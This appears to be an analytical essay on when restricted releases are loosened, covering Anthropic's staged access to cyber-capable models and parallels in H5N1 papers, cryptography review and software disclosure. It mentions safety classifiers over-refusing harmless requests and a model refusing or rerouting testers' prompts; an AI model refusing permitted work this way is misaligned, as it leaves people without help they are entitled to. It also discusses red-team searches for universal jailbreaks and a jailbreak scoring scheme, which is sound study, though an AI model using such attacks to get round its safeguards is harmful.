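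OpenAI's course looks steadier partly because it had promised less. It had never called a general model too dangerous for the public, so it had no release condition to break. Anthropic made a stronger claim in April, and outsiders could hold it to that claim in June.

### What pushed Anthropic to open up

Better safeguards are the best explanation for the launch of Fable, because without them Anthropic could not have separated the hacking skills from the rest of the model. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It then paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours.

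That result is reassuring but weaker than it sounds. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is

exp(−1000*r*)

which falls below 5% only if *r* is above 0.003. The test is therefore compatible with one jailbreak for every 330 hours of work, and attackers with a valuable target would put in far more hours than that. Anthropic also disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt. It replied that no developer can rule them out, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough to find that it can catch users of them early. For the same reason it began keeping Fable and Mythos customers' data for 30 days.

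In the October expansion, Anthropic switched off some safeguards for more people and relied on identity checks and security rules instead, so safeguards don't explain the wider access. By then, Anthropic also had to restrict some of the skills of its public model, Opus 5.5. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on one of the company's hacking tests with safeguards removed, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was using classifiers to keep the public away from skills that it had once restricted by withholding a whole model.

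On 2 June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had admitted about 200 at the time. Results from existing users supported the case for admitting more. One of them was Booz Allen, a partner consultancy that ranked Mythos first among 18 models. One of its analysts used Mythos to review eight systems in twelve days, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Booz Allen said this would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

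Anthropic's partners were already finding flaws faster than anyone could check and fix them, and more people searching the same software would add to the backlog. Anthropic's argument for widening access is strongest for organisations that maintain their own code and can patch what they find, which describes most of the 150 new partners and the customers of Claude Security. It is weaker for a freelance researcher who finds flaws in other people's products and reports them to an overworked volunteer.

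Complaints about blocked requests had a visible effect, though mainly on Fable. Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. When few users mean harm, this annoys many people. If 100 in every million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will block 99 harmful requests and about 20,000 harmless ones.

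Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of interruptions from its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted him in its coverage of Fable 5.1, which intervened in 85% fewer medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% less often per session on cybersecurity. For biology, Anthropic had asked experts which uses were benign, rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it. The company said the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests.

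A fall in interventions alone can't show whether a safeguard has become more accurate or merely looser. In the invented example, if the classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless requests instead of 2%, total interventions would drop by 60%. The drop would still be 60% if the classifier also began missing half the harmful requests, because harmful requests are so rare. Outsiders would need to know how many attacks the new classifier missed, and customers who have stopped seeing warnings can't tell them that.

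Anthropic also had a financial reason to widen access quickly. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once partners had used up their free credits. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, and Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. At those lower prices Anthropic had to sell to far more people, but its potential customers were hundreds of millions of users instead of about 200 organisations. Fable 5 was also twice the price of the company's Opus models. In September, investors widely expected Anthropic to file for a stock market listing.

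The research firm Forrester argued in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that Anthropic "was always going to ship Mythos" because a company about to go public would not withhold its best model indefinitely. This is a reasonable guess about motive, and Anthropic never promised to do so. It said in June that it had prioritized releasing Fable soon over sparing users false alarms. Commercial pressure is easy to see in the timing, but nothing published shows that it lowered the safety standard.

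The influence of rivals' releases is harder to judge, because several came so close together that almost any decision to widen access would have come shortly after one. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for nearly seven weeks when Fable 5 appeared. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a week before Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, and published the model's weights before Anthropic opened applications in October. The investor Gavin Baker called the timing "quite a flex" when Fable 5.1 came out before OpenAI's expected Astra model.

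Once the GLM-5.3 release let anyone download a model with strong hacking skills, turning away vetted defenders prevented less harm than it had in April, and those defenders needed access more. That alone would have been reason enough for Anthropic to widen access in October.

The government both restricted and widened access, sometimes within the same fortnight. The Commerce Department's order in June led to the only complete withdrawal in the series and the only documented tightening of Fable's classifiers. When restoring access, the developer promised to give officials early access to new models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing for joint research. But American agencies also wanted to use the models, and the government approved the partial return of Mythos 5. By the end of November, government security teams could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

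Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the June order an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds. Its objection was reasonable in this case if the flaws were as ordinary as it reported. The order shows that access to a hosted model can be restricted again after a public release, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

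### Clauses that let a rival's release lower the bar

Some developers' safety policies account for competition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

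Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that some precautions do little good unless every relevant developer takes them, and that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception. In February 2026, version 3 dropped the earlier promise to hold back any model that lacked the required safeguards, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that such promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

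These clauses are reasonable up to a point. When a dangerous capability is already freely available, one more company withholding it prevents little harm and deprives that company's customers. But the developer invoking the clause also decides whether the rival's model is comparable, and it has a product it wants to release. The choice of test can determine whether two models count as comparable, as it did for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

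OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's prevents two careful companies from weakening theirs in response to each other, because neither can use the clause to weaken its safeguards until another developer's are weaker. The promise doesn't help when a third developer's safeguards are as weak as GLM-5.3's, since nearly any commercial safeguard would be "more protective" than those.

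When Anthropic launched Fable, it said the safeguards were good enough and did not rely on any such exception. But three days later, in its objection to the government's order, it defended the safeguards partly by saying that they reduced Fable's risks to a level comparable to those of models already on the market. This relative standard becomes easier to meet whenever a competitor releases a riskier model.

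### Erosion or planned graduation

Nearly every step in the table could be read as either planned graduation or erosion. In planned graduation, a custodian restricts an item until it is safe enough to release, then releases it. In erosion, the custodian gives in to pressure and finds a justification. The users who gain access see no difference, and the people making the decision may not be sure which it is.

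A workable way to tell graduation from erosion is to check whether the developer stated a condition for release in advance and then met it unchanged. If it did, the release was graduation, however much money the developer made from it. If the developer first weakened, reinterpreted or dropped the condition, the release was erosion, even if it caused no harm. If the developer never stated a condition, the release was discretionary, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was graduation or erosion.

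In the case of Fable, Anthropic said in April and again on 2 June that a public release would need "highly robust safeguards" to prevent misuse of the model's cyber capabilities. The company said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built them. On 9 June it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

This can plausibly be read as graduation. Anthropic had named safeguards as the condition from the start and had spent months building them. Government bodies, private firms and its own staff had tested them for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch. Safeguards that are still in testing can pass within a week, and a cautious company would not call them finished until they had. Anthropic also released less than the general access to "Mythos-level capabilities" it had described in June. Fable's users got those capabilities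 except in the areas that had caused the alarm. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, as Anthropic had said in April.

The same testing also supports a less generous reading. If outsiders had been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks, then Anthropic knew on 2 June that the safeguards existed and that a launch was close. Its public statement that nobody had developed adequate safeguards was at best out of date. At worst, Anthropic had fixed the launch date and changed its standard to fit. Its wording did change between early June, when the safeguards had to "prevent" misuse, and a week later, when the aim was to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly. Anthropic also launched before AISI's testers had finished, although their progress towards a universal jailbreak was a reason to wait.

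The evidence about the safeguards themselves favours graduation. Anthropic reported at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, and that the government's testers at CAISI considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The Amazon finding was minor if Anthropic described it accurately. But nobody can test whether the condition stayed unchanged, because "highly robust" has no fixed meaning and the company that wanted to release the model also decided when the term applied. A hospital security chief who read the 2 June statement and planned for a long wait would have had seven days to prepare.

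The later steps do worse on this test, although they attracted much less attention. Anthropic announced in June and again in August that it would expand the Cyber Verification Program, so the October expansion was expected, but the company never said what would have to be true before an individual could safely use a Mythos model. It reduced Fable's interventions with the stated aim of causing fewer false alarms, but published no limit on how many real attacks the new classifiers could miss. Both decisions may well have been correct, but they were discretionary, and the pressures on Anthropic all pushed towards making them.

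A custodian can pass this test by choosing an easy condition, or fail it by changing its plans for good reasons, such as the arrival of GLM-5.3. It can avoid failing this way by saying in advance which events would change its plans, as the competitor clauses are meant to do. But if the exceptions are broad enough, almost any release counts as graduation, and the test is again too easy to pass.

### Whether the danger was overstated

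If Mythos was never very dangerous, Anthropic had little reason to restrict access to it and gave up little by loosening the restriction. The security company AISLE made the technical case for this view in April. It gave small, cheap models the sections of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight models it tried detected the most prominent flaw, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE concluded that much of the skill came from the system around the model and that defenders could get started without Mythos.

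AISLE had pointed its models at the right section of code, which removes most of the work of finding a flaw. An attacker facing millions of lines doesn't know where to look, and a model that also flags sound code will make the real flaw hard to pick out from the false alarms. An attacker who finds a flaw must still write a working attack. In one test that Axios reported, Mythos took 31 minutes to do this for a known flaw at the core of Windows.

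Anthropic profits from a reputation for building powerful models, so its own demonstrations are somewhat less reliable evidence than AISI's results. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it once. This doesn't show that Mythos could take over a well-defended company, but it is good evidence that the model was ahead of any other at the time.

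Anthropic's defence of Fable gave the sceptics a new argument. In April the company had restricted Mythos because the model's abilities were exceptional, but in June it argued that other models could do everything in the Amazon report. The two positions are compatible if, as the company said, the Amazon technique exposed only routine work that Fable's classifiers blocked as a precaution. Still, they show how hard it is for outsiders to tell which dangerous-sounding results matter. The companies had no common way of rating jailbreaks when the order came. Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting one, which scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily someone could discover it.

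A weaker version of the objection is that the danger was real but short-lived, and Nathan Lambert's view of GLM-5.3 supports this. As with GPT-2, though, the release could have been uneventful either because the restriction worked or because it was never needed.

### Who benefits while access is narrow

Restricting access also gives an advantage to the organisations that have it. The launch partners in April included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, which already had some of the best security teams in the world. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access. If 200,000 needed it, the lowest number consistent with Anthropic's "hundreds of thousands", 99.9% were still waiting.

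The usual reply is that these companies write the software everyone else runs, which is a good argument for choosing them first. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, the patch also reaches schools and small businesses that have never heard of Mythos. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups at the start and announced $35 million in credits in August. However, none of this helps organisations secure software they have written for themselves, or helps companies that cannot install patches quickly. They had to wait for Claude Security or the October programme.

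Narrow access also gives Anthropic something to sell. It sells scans by a model that most of its customers aren't allowed to use directly, and its partners can sell services built on the same model. Giving customers results without access to the model is safer, but it also means that every customer has to go through Anthropic or a company it has approved. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to keep some restrictions and loosen others, though this doesn't make the safety argument false. Fable's block on distillation, for example, protects both the public and the company's lead.

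Outsiders also can no longer check what they are missing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate the public model in June because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming test, this happened every time. Some testers withheld their private questions because Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days.

Foreign organisations also complain that the US government could cut them off overnight in June, and that American partners regained access to Mythos 5 first. The US government also takes part in reviewing every application for the highest level of the October programme. Supporters of this arrangement can answer that someone must decide who may practise attacks on power grids, and that an elected government has a better claim to do so than a company. Power grid operators in other countries will find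 that argument less persuasive than Americans will.

In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body drawn from companies and governments might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind. Under the October rules, Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

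## Why restrictions on dual-use papers are reversed

Anthropic controls Mythos by itself, but a scientific paper's authors, their funder, the journal and sometimes more than one government each have a say in its release. A restriction works only if most of them cooperate. In 2011 a US advisory board unanimously advised against publishing two papers on H5N1 bird flu in full. Four months later it changed its advice, in large part because nobody had found a way to give the withheld details only to those who needed them.

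### The H5N1 papers, 2011 to 2012

H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it, and health officials feared it would evolve to spread from person to person. In 2006 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) called for experiments on how that might happen. NIH then funded several, including one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the Universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo. Both teams produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people in flu research.

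The panel had paid close attention to laboratory safety, but one member recalled that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a reprint of a 2012 *Nature* feature. Those concerns emerged in September 2011, when Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him describing his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

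The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the papers were safe to publish. This board of outside experts, set up after the anthrax letters of 2001, could only advise. In October, eight members received the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. On 21 November, after hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods and data that would let someone repeat the work. It had never recommended such a restriction before.

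The Department of Health and Human Services announced on 20 December that it agreed with the board's advice to redact the details, and passed the advice to the authors and journals as a non-binding request. Board members later explained their reasons in a *Science* article, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought publishing the basic result would warn the world that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, while publishing the details could help someone cause a pandemic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction on principle but decided that the experiments were too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher, stressed that the board could not undo publication if it turned out to be a mistake.

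The government also promised a secure channel through which people with a legitimate need could get the full details. When it announced the plan, it had not yet worked out how to decide who qualified, send the material safely to many countries, or deal with any recipient who passed it on.

On 20 January 2012, the authors and other flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the journals held the papers back. The pause lasted about a year.

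In mid-February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and concluded that redaction was not workable for these two papers. They doubted that anyone could set up a secure channel quickly or keep the details confidential. They also thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, since the methods were not new. The group preferred full publication, but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety and security.

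Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, and NIH asked the board to look again. On 29 and 30 March, members read the new versions for two hours, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing. All 18 members who voted supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The board added that his paper should not include anything that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

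The US government accepted the new advice on 20 April, but Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government. It treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology, which required a licence under European Union rules. Fouchier objected that this was censorship and at first said he would publish without a licence. He then applied under protest and received it on 27 April. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015.

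*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. Counting from the December announcement, the restriction lasted a little over four months for Kawaoka's paper and six months for Fouchier's.

### What changed between November and March

The board had new information about the risk. In Geneva, the researchers explained that the modified viruses were not necessarily lethal to ferrets, which had not been clear to everyone who read the first manuscripts. Unpublished field data also suggested that knowing which genetic changes to look for might help health officials monitor wild viruses. The majority concluded that neither revised paper would be immediately useful to an attacker.

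Members disagreed about how much of this was new. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had seen nothing to convince him that the virus was less dangerous than the natural strain it came from. The minority thought Fouchier's revised paper would help an attacker directly. They also doubted the benefits, because natural viruses might evolve differently and existing monitoring could not detect a dangerous strain in time to stop it spreading.

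Every practical obstacle to restricted sharing applied equally to both papers, yet a third of the voters opposed publishing one and nobody opposed publishing the other. Opinions about the risk from each virus clearly affected the votes. But they explain the difference between the votes better than they explain the reversal, since in November the board had unanimously opposed publishing either paper in full.

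The lack of a secure channel for sharing the redacted details did more to change the board's options. Board member Kenneth Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the government "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good way to distribute them internationally and no agency would take on the job. By the March meeting, members understood that they could recommend only full publication or none.

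A member who thought restricted sharing was best, full publication second best and no publication worst would have voted for redaction in November and for full publication in March without changing their mind. The board's acting chair Paul Keim and several colleagues said after the vote that they would still have preferred controlled access. The 12 to 6 result therefore can't show how many members had come to think that full publication was the best policy.

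Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board that export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws would prevent the government from quickly setting up a channel for selective release. American export rules generally exempt research that its authors intend to publish openly. Withholding part of a paper can remove that exemption, so the government might have needed a licence for each foreign laboratory it wanted to help. It could have classified the material instead, but that would have shut out most of the foreign health officials the channel was meant to serve.

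Those officials had a strong claim to the results. Countries where H5N1 was circulating had spent years negotiating an agreement, adopted in May 2011, to provide virus samples in return for a share of the benefits from research on them. Indonesia had largely stopped sending samples in 2007 because it feared it could not afford the vaccines that foreign companies made from them. Fouchier and Kawaoka had received their samples through WHO's network. On 30 December, ten days after the American announcement, WHO warned that the research must not undermine the new agreement. The board's majority later gave the same worry as a reason to publish, saying that other countries might think the United States was using redaction to withhold useful health information, and might cooperate less as a result.

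Without that channel, the only remaining way to restrict the papers was to publish neither. International pressure made this option look worse, because publishing neither would have offended those countries even more than redaction.

The number of people who already knew the results was probably the weakest reason for the reversal. Over 40 board members and advisers took part in the first review, 22 people attended the Geneva meeting, and others had handled the papers at the laboratories and journals. If 100 people knew the details, the mean wait for a leak would be ten years at the invented rate used earlier, one leak per 1,000 person-years. But the outline of the work was already public after Malta and the methods were familiar, so a flu specialist had less need of a leak than most people.

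A working channel for sharing the details would have carried a larger risk of a leak. WHO's surveillance network included more than 130 national flu centres. If ten people at each had received the details, the group would have grown to 1,300 and the mean wait for a leak would have fallen to about nine months. At Grimes's lowest estimate of the leak rate, from the PRISM surveillance programme, the same group would wait almost 190 years. Nobody knew which figure was closer to the truth, and the government never got a channel working that could have tested them.

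### Whether the board corrected an error or gave way

The reversal can be seen as a correction, because the board knew little in November. Its members had judged the potential harm unusually large, partly because some of them believed the viruses were both lethal and easily spread, a belief that Fouchier's own description in Malta had encouraged. By March they had questioned Fouchier and Kawaoka, read clearer papers and heard from flu specialists, foreign officials and intelligence staff. An advisory board that changes its mind after learning more is doing its job, and the unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper suggests that even the most worried members found the new account of that virus convincing.

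Osterholm gave the opposing account in a letter to the board and its NIH director, Amy Patterson, which soon leaked to the press. He wrote that the March presentations had been one-sided and designed to produce a vote for publication. He also warned that Fouchier had described further unpublished work that would raise the same problems. Patterson disagreed with his complaints. Relman separately objected that he had not had time to assess new data that no outside scientist had reviewed.

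The board also had an awkward relationship with NIH, which had paid for the experiments, managed the board and funded some of its members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted it had crossed his mind that voting against NIH's wishes might be unwise, but said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". No evidence has emerged that any member voted out of fear. Even so, an agency that funds a project is badly placed to run the review of whether to publish it.

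The best evidence that the board gave way is in its own findings. Alongside its new advice, the majority wrote that some future results would be too dangerous to publish widely, and urged the government to build a secure way of sharing them as soon as possible. The board still supported restricted circulation, but it had found that the government could not provide it for these papers. In the same document, it still recommended a review of biosafety rules, one of the two things the Geneva meeting had wanted before publication.

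The reversal on Kawaoka's paper looks mainly like a correction. In reversing its decision on Fouchier's paper, the board corrected some of its beliefs about the virus but also accepted an outcome that several members liked less than their original recommendation.

Earlier planning would have helped. In 2007 the board proposed a system for identifying worrying research at the start of a project and recommended strategies for communicating sensitive results. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that successive administrations had still not officially responded to the proposed system when the H5N1 papers appeared more than four years later. The government issued a policy on 29 March 2012, the first day of the meeting at which the board reversed its advice. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had sat on the board, wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on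 how to oversee such research.

### The 1918 flu, botulinum and horsepox papers

The board had reviewed flu research once before, in 2005, when scientists reconstructed the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. It recommended publishing both papers in full, and the journals did so that October. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would have published regardless of the board's advice unless the government had classified the work. Keim later regretted that the board had not taken longer, because the papers raised many of the same issues as the H5N1 ones. Because no one restricted the 2005 papers, the government had no reason to design a channel it could have used six years later.

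A restriction worked better in 2013, when researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it. After consulting federal agencies, the team published its findings but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until there was an effective treatment. By 2015 other laboratories had shown that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, and the sequence was public.

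The California team had two advantages over the H5N1 board. It withheld one well-defined item instead of trying to remove everything useful from a paper, and it had stated a release condition that others could test. Officials also needed a working antitoxin more than the sequence, so there was less pressure to share the sequence widely. But other laboratories had to study the toxin before anyone could learn that it was less dangerous than it looked. If the California laboratory had refused to let anyone else examine the toxin, the restriction might have stayed in place after the reason for it was gone.

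A University of Alberta team led by David Evans synthesized horsepox, a relative of smallpox that was thought to be extinct in nature, with funding from a company that wanted to develop a smallpox vaccine. *Science* and *Nature Communications* declined the paper, but *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after its own committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Critics said that the paper would help anyone trying to recreate smallpox. Evans thought that scientists already knew such work was possible, and news of the synthesis had been public for six months before the paper appeared.

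Authors who can keep submitting a paper need only one editor to accept it, so the unilateralist's curse applies to journals as well as to researchers. If each journal has a 70% chance of refusing a risky paper, there is a 34% chance that three journals will all refuse it, and only a 3% chance that ten will. A refusal may not reflect a judgement about safety, since editors also turn down papers for lack of novelty. Journals could reduce the problem by telling each other why they refused a paper, though authors expect editors to keep submissions confidential.

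### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

American cryptographers once agreed to a system for reviewing papers before publication, which the H5N1 board lacked. The system began after the Stanford and MIT papers on public-key cryptography ended the NSA's near-monopoly on advanced work in the field. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing such research might break arms-export law. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, then withdrew both orders after protests.

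Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted an agreement with researchers, and the American Council on Education convened a group to negotiate one. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency would explain which passages it wanted changed or removed, and authors could refuse. One member, George Davida, who had received one of the secrecy orders, dissented. He thought restraints on research were unnecessary and would damage the field.

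Some researchers and institutions sent in their papers, and the NSA objected to few of them. But authors gained little from taking part and faced no penalty for skipping the review. The number of cryptographers was also growing quickly, and many of them worked outside the United States, where the arrangement did not apply. An American who delayed a paper at the NSA's request could lose credit to a foreign competitor who published first.

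Even a successful objection might achieve little. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox on two ciphers he had designed, and the company agreed not to publish it. But reviewers already had copies, and one reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it to an internet discussion group, where anyone could download it. By the 1990s the government was relying mainly on export controls over encryption software, and voluntary review had largely fallen out of use.

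The cryptographers could send their papers to the NSA for review but had too few reasons to do so. In the H5N1 case, the researchers and journals held back their papers for months, but the government had no system for passing the withheld details to the thousands of people abroad who were supposed to get them. The NSA had an easier task than NIH because it only had to read the papers itself.

### US policy since May 2025

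American policy has since moved towards stopping risky experiments before there is a paper to restrict. The government paused funding for some flu and coronavirus experiments from 2014 to 2017, then introduced special reviews for the riskiest projects. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe or virus new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

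The replacement came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. In the meantime, the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or changing which species it can infect. The list closely follows one in the policy of March 2012, but that policy covered only 15 named agents and toxins. It required agencies to review such projects and manage the risks, and treated refusing funds as a last resort. The 2026 policy covers any biological agent, and its ban on bringing back extinct agents would apply to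 work like the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

Research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes can still get federal money, but only if a new independent body reviews it and confirms that the ban does not cover it. Agencies may also fund work abroad if the laboratory meets American safety standards, but not work in countries, or by institutions, that the government lists as "of concern". A scientist who finds that a project may have crossed into banned research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report it could lose their funding and be barred from federal life sciences grants for up to five years.

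The policy set a timetable that runs into 2027.

| Deadline | What must be in place |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | The independent review body |
| 17 November 2026 | Guidance for research institutions, and lists of foreign entities of concern |
| 16 January 2027 | Review committees and trained staff at institutions; new terms in grants and contracts |

By early December the first two dates had passed and the third was six weeks away. The suspension ordered in 2025 remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists, so any delay prolongs the stricter temporary rule. About 40 projects the government paused in 2025 were to stay paused, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute.

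NIH has also been rewriting related rules. In August it published a draft biosafety policy covering all biological hazards, with comments due by 19 October. On 13 November it issued guidance requiring the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* gives the compliance date as 13 July 2027 for synthetic DNA and October 2027 for equipment that makes it.

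Scientists gave the July policy a mixed reception. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some who wanted tighter rules feared its vague wording would cause confusion. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down such broadly defined research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. The tuberculosis projects support the complaint about breadth, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

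For papers, the policy changes much less. It only asks journals to consider setting up reviews for potentially dangerous work. Authors must describe their precautions only if a journal asks. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, and a funded project's safety plan can include telling publishers about the work before submission. Officials may also count the danger of the information itself when they decide whether an experiment could seriously harm society. This lets them consider publication before the work starts, as the board had recommended in 2007.

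The policy would probably have kept American money out of Fouchier's experiment, but it does not directly bind private laboratories that take no federal money, or foreign laboratories supported by their own governments. The order directed officials to look for ways to cover private research, which will need new legislation according to the policy. Computer-only work, including the design of new biological agents, also remains eligible for funding unless it involves an entity of concern. If any of this research leads to another alarming paper, the policy provides no secure channel for sharing its details, though the board asked the government to build one in 2012.

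## Withheld software flaws and test results

Someone who finds a software flaw has an easier task than the officials who tried to share the H5N1 details, because usually only the software's maker needs to know at first. Coordinated disclosure also sets a date for the restriction to end. This depends on the maker fixing the flaw before anyone else finds it, which became harder in 2026 because AI found thousands of flaws at once, often the same ones for different people.

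### How a deadline works

Someone who privately reports a software flaw usually gives the maker 90 days to release a fix, then publishes the flaw even if there is still no fix. Many also withhold the technical details for some weeks after a fix comes out, so that users have time to install it.

A software maker with no deadline can keep postponing a fix, because the work costs money now and users can't complain about a flaw they don't know exists. A finder who expects this delay may publish the flaw at once, which puts pressure on the maker but also informs attackers before there is a fix. With a publication deadline, the maker can't avoid publicity by waiting, and the finder gets credit within months without exposing users in the meantime. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), the best deadline is long enough for the maker to write a patch and short enough to give the maker a reason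 to start. *FLARE-AI* (2026) cites 2010 research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' patches.

The threat to publish a software flaw works only if the finder is willing to carry it out. Publishing before the flaw is patched puts users at risk, so a conscientious finder will want to grant extensions, and a software maker who can count on extensions has no real deadline.

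### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

If others find a given flaw at a yearly rate *r*, the chance that it stays unknown to them for *t* years is

exp(−*rt*)

Researchers usually report the share *s* of flaws that someone else finds within a year, which corresponds to *r* = −ln(1 − *s*). Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite a 2017 estimate of 5.7% by the research organisation RAND. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the share at 15% to 20% in *Taking Stock*, also published in 2017. RAND studied flaws that their finders kept for private use, which may have been harder to find than flaws that people report.

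| Share that others find within a year | Chance within 90 days | Chance within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| 81% (illustration for 2026) | 33% | 13% |

At the older rates, a finder could stay quiet for 90 days and be fairly confident that nobody else would find the flaw. The last row is a guess at how far AI may have changed this, based on an estimate by a developer of Samba, a program for sharing files between computers. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that people were reporting "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. He gave no period, so the figure in the table rests on the assumption that the second report arrives within 90 days.

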